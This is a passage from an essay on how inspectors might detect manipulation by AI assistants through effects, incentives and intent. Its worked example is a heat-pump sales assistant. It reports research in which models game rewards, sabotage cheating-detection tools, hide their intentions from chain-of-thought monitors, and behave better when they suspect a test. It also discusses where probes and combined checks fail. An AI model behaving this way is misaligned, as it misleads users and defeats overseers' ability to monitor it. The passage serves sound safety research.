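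More recent experiments suggest that learned deception can be narrow. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained to win games in which some players hide their roles. The trained model's win rate on the hidden side rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against one opponent but stayed at 37.5% against another, so it had apparently learned what fooled a particular opponent. Longer training raised its win rate on the games used in training from 81.1% to 85.6%, while its win rate on other games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%.

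Judging by these experiments, incentives are a useful warning sign. They predict which way training will push a model better than they predict how far it will go, which tactics it will use or whether those tactics will work on someone else.

### What the reward leaves out

A system can also learn to manipulate people by imitating the text it trains on, even when its reward gives it no reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues note that this text includes examples of manipulation, in novels and elsewhere, and that developers would struggle to filter them out because manipulation is often subtle.

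Companies also create incentives when they choose which version of a product to release. Suppose a company builds ten assistants that differ by chance in how confident they leave householders, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that more confident householders buy more heat pumps. On average, the best-selling version would leave people about 0.08 more confident than a typical version. If the company based ten new versions on that one and again chose the best seller, the average householder's confidence would rise from 0.60 to about 0.75 over the two rounds, even though no reward used in training included confidence. The inspector could add this to the diagram by treating the company's choice of version as another decision and sales as its reward.

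A model may also learn goals that go beyond what training rewarded. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about deceiving its developers. When the researchers asked it to help build tools for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

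Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, although the model continued to cheat. Both versions earned reward for the same actions, so analysing the reward alone would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, but that a model could still pursue them because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

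It may also be hard to draw a diagram that matches what a model has learned. "Belief" and "preference" are convenient nodes for an inspector, but a model may not represent people in those terms. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system's planning could influence someone's mind without looking like planning to do so. They find some encouragement in interpretability, the study of models' internal activity. Researchers have found patterns inside game-playing systems that correspond to recognisable facts, such as the status of the flag in capture-the-flag, but a householder's trust in an assistant is much less clearly defined.

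These gaps matter less when a developer uses incentives to decide how to train a model than when a regulator uses them to certify that the model is safe. Removing a reward for overselling is worthwhile even if the assistant has other reasons to oversell, but the absence of that reward doesn't show that the assistant is honest.

### Why persuasive power enlarges what remains

A reward for influencing people matters little if the system can't influence them. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system's incentive to change people depends on how easily it can do so. As systems become more persuasive, a once harmless flaw in the reward can begin to favour manipulation.

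In the table, the honest answer still has a quality of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.60. The overselling answer becomes more persuasive, but its quality stays at 0.7.

| Confidence after overselling | Reward for overselling | Difference from honest answer | Overselling pays if confidence makes up more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.725 | −0.025 | 57% of the reward |
| 0.85 | 0.775 | +0.025 | 44% |
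| 0.95 | 0.825 | +0.075 | 36% |

A developer who gave confidence a weight of 40% would be safe with the first two assistants but not with the third. An inspector who had approved the reward for one generation of models could be wrong about the next, even though nobody had changed the reward.

In this example, the gain from overselling is limited because confidence can't exceed 1. If confidence made up less than a third of the reward, even an assistant that made the householder certain would get a higher reward by being honest. But that assumes overselling always lowers quality by the same amount. A more skilful assistant might mislead her with accurate, well-chosen facts and lose only 0.05 in quality. If it could still raise her confidence to 0.95, overselling would get a higher reward than honesty whenever confidence made up more than an eighth of the reward.

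The quality score is also vulnerable if people provide it. An assistant that can persuade the householder may also be able to persuade a rater that a slanted answer is excellent. Even with the householder's confidence removed from the formula, the assistant could then raise its reward by influencing what the rater believes.

### Research that would make incentives tractable

The most direct step would be to audit the data developers use to calculate rewards. Specialists who hadn't seen the users' ratings could score the quality of the answers in a sample of conversations, and users could report their confidence before and after each conversation. A statistical model could then estimate how much answer quality and the change in confidence each contributed to the rating. If increased confidence raised ratings among answers of equal quality, the developer would have reason to suspect that the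 rewards encourage overselling.

These audits should sample vulnerable users separately. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users, too few to reveal much about differences within the group. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also calls for audits of training environments, because better simulations of human decisions could help developers train models to exploit people's known weaknesses.

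Controlled training comparisons would show which incentives models act on. Researchers could train several copies of the same model on the same conversations, changing only whether confidence counts towards the reward. They would record the causal diagram's predictions in advance, then test the copies on simulated users who weren't in the training data and, where safe, on people. Repeating this with more and less persuasive starting models would show whether overselling appears near the thresholds in the table. Training another set of copies on text without sales material would help separate the effects of imitation from those of reward.

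Researchers also need causal graphs of how language models are actually trained. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied causal influence diagrams to language models. MONA has since provided one for multi-step training, but its nodes are general states and rewards rather than specific things like a user's trust. Experiments could test individual arrows in these graphs. For example, researchers could give one group of raters independent evidence that made them less confident about heat pumps, then show that group and a second group the same accurate answer. If the first group gave lower ratings, the raters' beliefs probably affected the reward. The answer needs to be accurate because the extra evidence might otherwise lower ratings by helping raters notice mistakes.

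Outside inspectors can do little of this without disclosure from companies. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely give researchers access to their recommender systems and have little reason to help anyone find manipulation that could damage their reputation. A useful disclosure would list the feedback that enters the reward, the weight of each part, the period over which training sums rewards, and the measures the company uses to choose between versions. A regulator could check the disclosure by submitting pairs of honest and overselling answers and seeing which answer in each pair the company's reward system scores higher.

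## Attributing intent to an AI system

An assistant may never have learned to oversell, even if the company's reward system scores overselling above honesty. An inspector who targets intent therefore examines the trained assistant itself to find out why it told the householder what it did.

### The case for intent

Carroll and colleagues value intent because it identifies systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate. An assistant that learned about heat pumps from sales brochures may exaggerate the savings, but it will do so in much the same way for everyone. An assistant trying to make a sale adapts to obstacles. If the householder distrusts its savings figures, it talks about grants, and if she dismisses the grants, it talks about comfort. Blocking one tactic leaves it with the others, so manipulation in a few tested cases suggests it may also manipulate in untested ones.

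Intent also doesn't depend on how strong the effect is. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but happens to hit. He intended the death despite the poor odds. If poor odds ruled out intent, people could attempt long shots with impunity. Similarly, an assistant that tries to mislead people intends to do so whether it moves them by one point or by thirty. The inspector therefore doesn't need a control group that AI has never influenced, and her question stays the same as AI becomes more persuasive.

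She still has to ask which effect the system aims for, since a tutor also intends to change beliefs. Unlike the tutor, the overselling assistant chooses statements for the confidence they produce, whether or not the evidence supports that confidence.

### What criminal law counts as intent

Lawyers have long had to infer intent from conduct, and Ashton bases his definitions of intent for algorithms on their work. Direct intent means aiming at a result, whether or not the person enjoys it, as a dental patient aims to have a tooth out without wanting the pain. The law also treats the means to an end as intended. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By that reasoning, an assistant that makes the householder overconfident to get her to sign a contract also intends the overconfidence.

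Oblique intent covers side effects that someone foresees as virtually certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if his plan works. Similarly, an assistant might aim only for a good rating while foreseeing that its answer will leave the user overconfident. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than by design. He adds that oblique intent should be easier to establish than direct intent, because a court wouldn't have to identify the algorithm's ultimate aim. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), he judges how certain a side effect is by assuming that the main aim succeeds, so a bomber can't excuse himself by pointing out that his bomb was unreliable.

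Both kinds of intent depend on what the accused foresaw, which a jury has to infer. A judge in an English murder trial told jurors that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look inside. Ashton observes that people can look inside an algorithm, but they may find no foresight there. Some game-playing systems have reached superhuman strength through "model-free" learning, in which a system learns which moves work without predicting their consequences.

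His most basic definition has four conditions: the system had other actions available, it can recognise the result when it happens, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. An assistant that never learns whether the householder signed might fail the second condition for the sale, though it could still recognise from her replies that she had become more confident.

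### Intent as a reason for acting

Computer scientists have tried to make the idea exact. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the thought that someone intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted as they did had the action made no difference to it. To apply this, they take the action that the agent chose, a, and hold some outcome, O, at the value that a gave it. They then ask whether an alternative action, a′, would have been at least as good for the agent:

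E[U(a)] ≤ max E[U(a′, with O held at its value under a)]

U is how much the agent values what happens, and the maximum is over a chosen set of alternatives. The agent acted in order to affect O if the condition is met and would not be met with fewer outcomes held fixed.

Half of the heat pump assistant's reward depended on the quality of its answer and half on the householder's confidence. The assistant scored 0.775 when it oversold and 0.75 when it was honest. We assume for now that it values exactly what training rewarded.

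| Held at its value under overselling | Reward for the honest answer | At least as good as overselling (0.775)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | No |
| Answer quality (0.7) | 0.65 | No |
| Her confidence (0.85) | 0.875 | Yes |

If she were going to be confident anyway, the assistant would do better to answer honestly. This means it oversold to raise her confidence, and the drop in quality was a side effect.

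The verdict depends on which alternatives the inspector considers. Suppose the only alternative is a vague reply with a quality of 0.3 that leaves her confidence at 0.40. Overselling beats it on both quality and confidence, so under the definition the assistant is aiming at both. The honest answer also beats the vague reply on both, so it gets the same verdict. The inspector can tell the two apart only if she includes the honest answer among the alternatives to overselling.

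Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar point with a man who saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his new shoes. His concern for the shoes doesn't appear if we compare his choice only with doing nothing, but it does if we include the option that society would consider right, which is saving both people. An inspector who looks for intent therefore also has to make a value judgment, because she has to decide what an honest answer would have been. That is still much easier than finding out what the householder would believe after a day of study.

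In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, which says that an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it is trying to affect. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender that is rewarded for watch time and whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender scores highest when the user is asleep, but it can't cause the user to fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, it intends the user to "watch" while asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it does cause. Ward and colleagues avoid this by tying intent to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and they prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can affect.

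They also prove that intent requires the same path in a causal influence diagram as an incentive does. But an incentive concerns what the best possible behaviour would gain from, while intent concerns why the system behaved as it did. Their definition covers only direct intent, so under it the insurance bomber did not intend the deaths.

Applying these definitions requires knowing what the system expects and values. In the table, the training reward stands in for what the system values, but a trained assistant may have learned other goals. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model's representation of the world is usually implicit and hard to access.

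### Acting as if

Carroll and colleagues define manipulation by behaviour alone. As Tarsney quotes them, a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" intentionally and covertly. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommended this reading to European lawmakers, whose draft banned "purposefully manipulative" techniques without defining them. A regulator could then apply the word "purposefully" to a system without claiming that it reasons as people do.

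Tarsney objected that erratic behaviour can still push people steadily in one direction. An assistant might praise heat pumps to some people and criticise them to others, contradict itself on running costs, and still leave the average user more enthusiastic than the evidence warrants. No single purpose would explain its behaviour, yet it would mislead people. This is a good objection to making intent part of the definition of manipulation. It is a weaker objection to treating intent as one thing to check, because an inspector can look for intent to produce a single outcome, such as a purchase, without explaining everything else the system does.

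### Changing what is at stake

Ward and colleagues turned their definition into a test of behaviour. An inspector guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, that outcome was probably among its reasons. For example, a game-playing program had learned to run to the end of each level, where the designers had always put a coin. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. A version trained with coins in varied places did change course.

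The researchers tried the same thing with GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model discussed the aspirin. Getting him to seek help was evidently one of the reasons for its first answer. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead.

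The test did not work as intended in a third case, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the outcome the researchers meant to fix.

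To apply the test to the heat pump assistant, an inspector could ask it in each conversation how much the householder would save in a year, changing only what the assistant knows about the householder's situation.

| What the assistant knows | If it repeats slanted brochures | If it is after a sale |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't decided | Exaggerates the saving | Exaggerates the saving |
| She signed a binding contract yesterday | Exaggerates it as much | Has no reason to exaggerate |
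| She distrusts savings estimates | Exaggerates it as much | Switches to grants or comfort |

The inspector has to ask the same question in both kinds of conversation because an honest assistant also adapts. With a householder who has already signed, it would reasonably discuss maintenance and leave out the comparison with gas boilers. But the expected saving on a given house doesn't depend on whether the householder has signed. If the assistant's estimates had a standard deviation of £200, the inspector would need about 250 conversations of each kind to detect an exaggeration of £50. Software can run these in an afternoon without any householder taking part, so the result doesn't rely on the judgment of anyone the assistant has influenced.

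A negative result rules out only the aim that the inspector tested. An assistant that aims for good ratings might exaggerate just as much to a householder who has already signed, since people like to hear that they chose well. To detect that aim, the inspector would have to tell the assistant that the householder is already convinced, or that nobody will rate the conversation. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible.

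The altered conversations also have to change one thing at a time, which is difficult with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models' beliefs shift easily with context and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that reads about a salesman and a hesitant customer may write the salesman's lines because that is how such scenes usually go.

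Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found support for both the test and the warnings. He ran guessing games and simulated stock trading with models from two families. Some behaviour looked deceptive but arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. In other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for deceiving, which is the kind of evidence an inspector would want. He argues that even a mechanism for deception doesn't show that the model is an agent that deceives. An inspector can accept that, because intent in the sense used here requires only that the effect on the person helped to select the output.

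*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises researchers who infer deception without ruling out other explanations. One of its examples is a study in which a model, cast as an assistant at a fictional car manufacturer, failed to mention a request. The study called this spontaneous deception. But the omission could have other causes, and only further comparisons would show whether the model left the request out to keep information from the reader.

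### When the assistant recognises a test

The comparison fails if the assistant behaves honestly whenever it suspects a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both evaluations and real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects to calling this "evaluation awareness", because all the models had done was sort transcripts with above-chance accuracy when asked.

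Another experiment that year came closer to showing that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also stated more often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it did so. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

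Suppose the heat pump assistant exaggerates by £200 when it thinks a conversation is real and answers honestly when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of the inspector's conversations, the average exaggeration she sees is £40, and she needs about 390 conversations of each kind to detect it. If it recognises 95%, the average falls to £10 and she needs about 6,300. More conversations can make up for partial recognition, but not for an assistant that recognises every test.

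The inspector can make the test harder to recognize by changing a single sentence in real conversations, used with the users' permission. She could also compare householders in ordinary use who happen to have signed with those who haven't, but the two groups would differ in other ways, so she would lose some of the control that makes the test convincing.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If the assistant writes "she is wavering, so leave out the winter figures", the inspector hardly needs an experiment to infer intent. Smith and colleagues' warning interface relied on this kind of evidence.

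The chatbot in that experiment had instructions to write a plan and follow it. Other models don't always write down what influenced their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An inspector who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases. But the Anthropic experiment tested whether models mention hints, which take little reasoning to use. A plan to make the householder anxious in October and sell to her in January probably needs more written reasoning than a single slanted answer does.

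Reasoning can be very informative when a task does require it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60%. When they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and continued to cheat. A developer who trains an assistant until its reasoning looks harmless may destroy the evidence without changing the behaviour. A target that allows this fails the third requirement.

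Models' reasoning can also become harder to read as the models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported decreased monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. Companies have commercial reasons to let models reason in whatever way works best, even if people can't follow it.

The experiments on hints and programming show whether a monitor can notice a shortcut or a cheat, but not whether it would notice an assistant choosing accurate statements because they mislead. The reasoning behind such an answer might contain only "emphasise the benefits most relevant to this user", which an honest assistant could also write. If a person has to decide what that sentence means, a very persuasive system might write reasoning that persuades her too.

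### Probes and audits

Interpretability researchers try not to rely on anything the model writes. They can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Researchers train the probe on examples of honest and dishonest answers until its scores separate the two.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research did this with Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. They then tested their probes on situations such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information and a model deliberately underperforming. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still thought this too weak for a robust defence.

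A false-positive rate of 1% is a serious problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, and one in 1,000 is manipulative. A probe that caught 95% of the manipulative conversations would flag 950 of them, along with about 9,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct. The probe could still help an inspector decide which conversations to examine, but she couldn't penalise a company based on a single alarm.

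A probe may also detect falsehood rather than an intention to deceive. *Position* (2026) sets out stress tests in which a model says false things without trying to fool the user. The model speaks sarcastically, plays a medieval peasant who knows nothing of modern science, joins a game in which only wrong answers count, or translates someone else's lie. A probe that flags these statements as deceptive has learned to recognise falsehood, not intent.

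A probe for manipulation should also be tested on cases where the assistant misleads the householder with accurate but one-sided facts, because a probe that detects only lies would miss them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on lying, concealment and deliberate underperformance, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect one-sided selection of true statements.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers who want to test a detector need examples they know to be strategic deception rather than a reflex. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the model believed, which is one of the things the detector was meant to reveal.

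Researchers can avoid this circularity by training a known aim into a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring systems that companies use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it would do odd things to try to raise its score. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could study its internal activity and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

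This is closer to manipulation than the probe experiments are, since the model chose its outputs for their effect on the judge. However, the judge was a program, and the effect was a higher score. Every team examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise can't show how often such an audit would find one in a model that had none. It suggests that an outside inspector who can only chat with an assistant is at a great disadvantage.

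Gurnee and colleagues published work in July 2026 on verbalizable representations, which are those a model could put into words. An inspector who could read these reliably might find an aim that the assistant was able to state but left out of its reasoning. She would still miss anything that shaped the answer but that the model could not have put into words.

### Manipulation with no aim to find

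Getting better at reading what models represent wouldn't help with a system that manipulates without aiming to. Over millions of rated conversations, an assistant might learn to mention grants early and winter performance late, without predicting how this will affect the householder. The habit would survive training because it earned good ratings, just as model-free game-playing systems keep moves that were rewarded. An inspector could read everything the assistant represents and correctly find no plan to mislead anyone, but the householder would end up just as overconfident as if there had been one.

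The behavioural test might clear this assistant too, because the assistant would exaggerate just as much to someone who had already signed. This matters more as AI becomes more persuasive, because training can make its habits more effective without making them more deliberate.

*AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, defines deception without reference to intent. It counts a system as deceptive if its signals lead someone to a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the system. This definition covers the assistant with the habit if we are willing to say what it believes, but the inspector must again measure effects.

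Some philosophers still require a mental state for manipulation, but one much weaker than a plan to mislead. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a form of influence because it works and are indifferent to whether it shows the other person good reasons. On his account, an assistant that pursues the sale and says whatever brings it about is manipulating the householder even if it never represents her as misled.

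Many trained systems are better described as indifferent than as malicious, but a test for manipulation based on indifference may cover too many of them. An assistant trained purely on ratings might give an accurate answer only because accuracy happens to earn good ratings. It would be as indifferent to the householder's reasons as the overselling assistant, yet it seems wrong to call its accurate answer manipulative. She still has reason to worry, because the assistant would stop being accurate as soon as inaccurate answers earned higher ratings.

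An inspector could use an assistant's behaviour to test whether it is guided by reasons or only by effects. She would hold the persuasive effect of a claim constant and change whether it is a good reason. Suppose the assistant often mentions a £7,500 grant, and the inspector gives it a document, hidden from the householder, showing that the grant closed last week. The householder would find the grant just as attractive because she doesn't know it has closed. An assistant guided by reasons drops or corrects the claim, while one guided only by effects has no cause to. The same method works for true statements. The inspector could add evidence that makes an accurate figure misleading for this house and see whether the assistant qualifies it.

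A mere habit would show up here, since it doesn't respond to the document either. But incompetence would too, because a weak model might overlook the document. The inspector could check for that by asking the assistant whether the grant is still open. If it knows the grant has closed but keeps recommending it, she has evidence of at least indifference.

### Intent imputed to developers and deployers

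Lawyers instead reply that the intent of the people behind the system can stand in for the system's own. A scammer who has a language model write his phishing emails intends the fraud, so nobody needs to examine the model. Ashton adds that when someone uses an unwitting person to commit a crime, the law already treats the unwitting person as a tool.

The reply is weaker when nobody wanted the result. Ashton considers algorithms that learn on their own to do something that would be criminal if a person did it. A company that failed to foresee this might be negligent, but the more serious crimes require a higher level of intent. The company couldn't easily be an accomplice either, since that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and an algorithm can't. He thinks defining intent for algorithms would help, because owners would find it harder to claim that they didn't know what their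 system was trying to do. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame shows how this could work. It compares what someone did with an alternative, and multiplies the difference in the probability of harm, δ, by an allowance for cost:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. Suppose the assistant misleads 30% of householders and a version trained without the reward for confidence would mislead 10%, a difference of 0.20. If that version costs the company 2 units more and N is 10, the company's degree of blame is 0.16.

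The probabilities used to judge a company can differ from the ones it had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. A company that never tested its assistant for overselling would then be judged no more leniently than one that tested it and ignored the result.

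Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that companies can readily foresee problems with chatbots. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day in 2016 after it began producing Nazi propaganda, and Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots before releasing them in 2023. These examples show that companies know chatbots can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that a company should have known its assistant would exaggerate the savings from heat pumps to hesitant customers. Carroll and colleagues report the legal scholar Lauren Willis's related worry that personalised marketing produces so many versions of a message that the company may be unable to monitor them all or recover them afterwards.

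Imputing intent to companies gives the householder someone to hold responsible and gives companies a reason to look for manipulation before release. But a court usually acts after the harm, and it has to establish what the assistant tended to do before it can decide what the company should have foreseen. Imputed intent therefore works best with a duty to run specified tests and keep the results, so that a company can't choose to stay ignorant.

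### Planted aims and blind audits

The most useful next experiment would extend the audit by Marks and colleagues to manipulation. Researchers would train several kinds of assistant that give similar slanted advice for different reasons, along with honest assistants as controls. One kind would slant its advice to make a sale, another would have learned its slant from brochures, and a third would say whatever earns good ratings. Auditors would then classify the assistants without knowing which was which, and only some auditors would have access to the models' internal activity.

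The audits need many honest assistants as controls. If auditors examined ten and wrongly accused none, their true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With sixty and still no false accusations, that limit would fall to about 5%. Training so many large models would be expensive, but small adaptations of a shared model should cost much less, provided the auditors can't recognise them by their common origin. A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so success in these audits would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting the methods.

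Researchers could use the same assistants to test probes on statements that are true but misleading, ideally by comparing identical sentences said with different aims. One assistant might tell an undecided householder that heat pumps run cheaply in mild weather, leaving out the winter figures so that she will buy one. Another might say the same to an engineer who has just asked about mild weather. A probe that distinguishes the two cases may be detecting something about the aim, especially if it still does when the inspector swaps the listeners. It should also not flag the model for being sarcastic or translating a lie. Researchers would then train a copy of each assistant to evade the probe and measure how accurate the probe remains.

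Developers can keep a model's reasoning readable mainly by not putting training pressure on it. They could leave the chain of thought out of the reward, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its aims there, and use monitors of reasoning only to decide what to investigate. They could also train matched models with and without this pressure and publish the difference in performance. They should rerun the experiments with hints on every new model, replacing the hints with facts about the user, such as that she is tired or recently bereaved. Counting the cases where such a fact changes the advice but the reasoning never mentions it would show how much an inspector would miss by relying on the reasoning.

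## Combining effects, incentives and intent

Checking effects, incentives and intent can lead to different verdicts on the same assistant, so an inspector who checks all three needs a rule for combining them. Among researchers who recommend combining criteria, some would call influence manipulative only if it met every criterion, some would act on any one of them, and others would apply each at a different stage of a system's life.

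### Requiring every criterion

Franklin and colleagues recommended a definition to European lawmakers that required all three of incentive, intent and covertness. The draft law had separate conditions on distorted behaviour and harm, so a regulator would have had to prove effects as well.

The argument for such a long list of conditions is that a shorter one would count accidents as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a definition requiring incentive, covertness and harm, but not intent, would still include a single random action during training.

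But each added condition also excludes some real cases. Franklin and colleagues concede that people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it, so a strict covertness test would miss such cases. The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of rule, even without a covertness condition.

| Assistant | Incentive to mislead | Intent to mislead | Misleading effect | Manipulative if all three are required | Manipulative if any one is enough |
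|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversells to make a sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to oversell, but the householder isn't convinced | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Learned a slanted habit from users' ratings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeats sales brochures | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would earn more by overselling but answers honestly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The narrow definition is suited to severe penalties, because it rarely condemns an honest system. However, it excludes the assistant with the slanted habit.

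### Letting any criterion suffice

El-Sayed and colleagues give the best reason for broader rules. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm, which results from what she then believes or does. Either can occur without the other. Someone may be persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The result is outcome harm without manipulation. A failed attempt to manipulate can do process harm alone.

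El-Sayed and colleagues want companies to address harms from both process and outcomes, but they concentrate on process because companies had mostly dealt with outcomes. Outcomes also depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The process has fewer confounding causes, and they think that preventing manipulation would also prevent many bad outcomes, since people make worse decisions when something exploits their biases.

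Two of their arguments are weaker than they look. They say people widely agree that manipulation is harmful, but people agree much less about which conversations are manipulative. They also rely on a link between process and outcome, which is uncertain because Google DeepMind's later experiments found that how often manipulative cues appeared didn't consistently predict whether the manipulation succeeded.

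El-Sayed and colleagues' argument supports acting on either kind of harm, but they don't claim that a single warning sign proves manipulation. Acting on a harm is different from calling a system manipulative because of its reward alone. For example, the developer of the last assistant in the table should fix its reward, but nobody has a reason to punish honest answers.

### Different criteria at different stages

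That suggests matching each criterion to a decision that someone has to make anyway.

| Stage | Question | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Does the reward favour misleading people? | Change the reward |
| Before release | Does the assistant bend its claims to make a sale, or use manipulative cues? | Retrain it or delay the release |
| After release | Do householders end up further from their informed view? | Restrict or withdraw it |

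Carroll and colleagues' case for changing incentives supports the first step, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* supports the second. In that paper, Akbulut and colleagues argue that evaluators have to examine process before release, because a model's behaviour is what they can reliably observe at that point. Evaluators also can't ethically do serious harm to volunteers to find out whether a model would cause it.

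The staged approach doesn't require agreement on a definition of manipulation. A developer can remove a reward for overselling without deciding whether the assistant has manipulated anyone. The approach's main weakness is that it measures effects last, when the assistant has reached the most people and researchers have the fewest uninfluenced people left for comparison. Releasing the assistant gradually, with some randomly chosen households waiting a year, would help with both problems.

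### What combining checks does to errors

A rule for combining evidence is different from a definition of manipulation. Suppose experts have planted manipulative conversations among honest ones, so the correct labels are known. Three checks each catch 70% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 10% of the honest ones. If the checks err independently, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the manipulative conversations, and at least one catches the other 97.3%.

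The last three columns assume 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are manipulative.

| Alarms required | Manipulative caught | Honest flagged | Number caught | Number wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97.3% | 27.1% | 97 | 2,683 | 3.5% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% | 78 | 277 | 22% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% | 34 | 10 | 78% |

The best rule depends on what happens after an alarm. A single alarm may justify having someone read a conversation, even if most of the conversations flagged this way turn out to be innocent, but it would be a very poor basis for a fine.

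These figures change a great deal if the checks share a weakness. Suppose 20% of manipulative conversations defeat all three checks at once, while each check still catches 70% overall. Each must then catch 87.5% of the remaining conversations, since 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. The share that at least one check catches is:

0.8 × (1 − 0.125³) = 79.8%

The share missed has risen from 2.7% to 20.2%, although no check has become less accurate. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot raise the share caught above 80%.

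When the checks share a weakness, the two-of-three rule catches 76.6% of manipulative conversations, down from 78.4% when the checks are independent. The all-three rule improves to 53.6% because the checks agree more often. Acting on any single alarm loses most of its advantage. It catches only about three more of every hundred manipulative conversations than the two-of-three rule does, but still flags nearly ten times as many honest ones. If one conversation in 100 is manipulative, acting on any single alarm is better than the two-of-three rule only when missing a manipulative conversation is more than about 730 times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest one. With independent checks, the threshold was about 130 times.

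The three checks can also raise false alarms on the same conversations. An assistant that firmly tells a man with chest pain to see a doctor is trying to change his behaviour, probably succeeds, and may earn a good rating for it, so all three checks could flag this honest advice. If half of each check's false alarms fell on the same 5% of honest conversations, the all-three rule would wrongly flag about 5% of honest conversations instead of 0.1%, or about 500 instead of 10 in the example above.

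### Why checks might fail together

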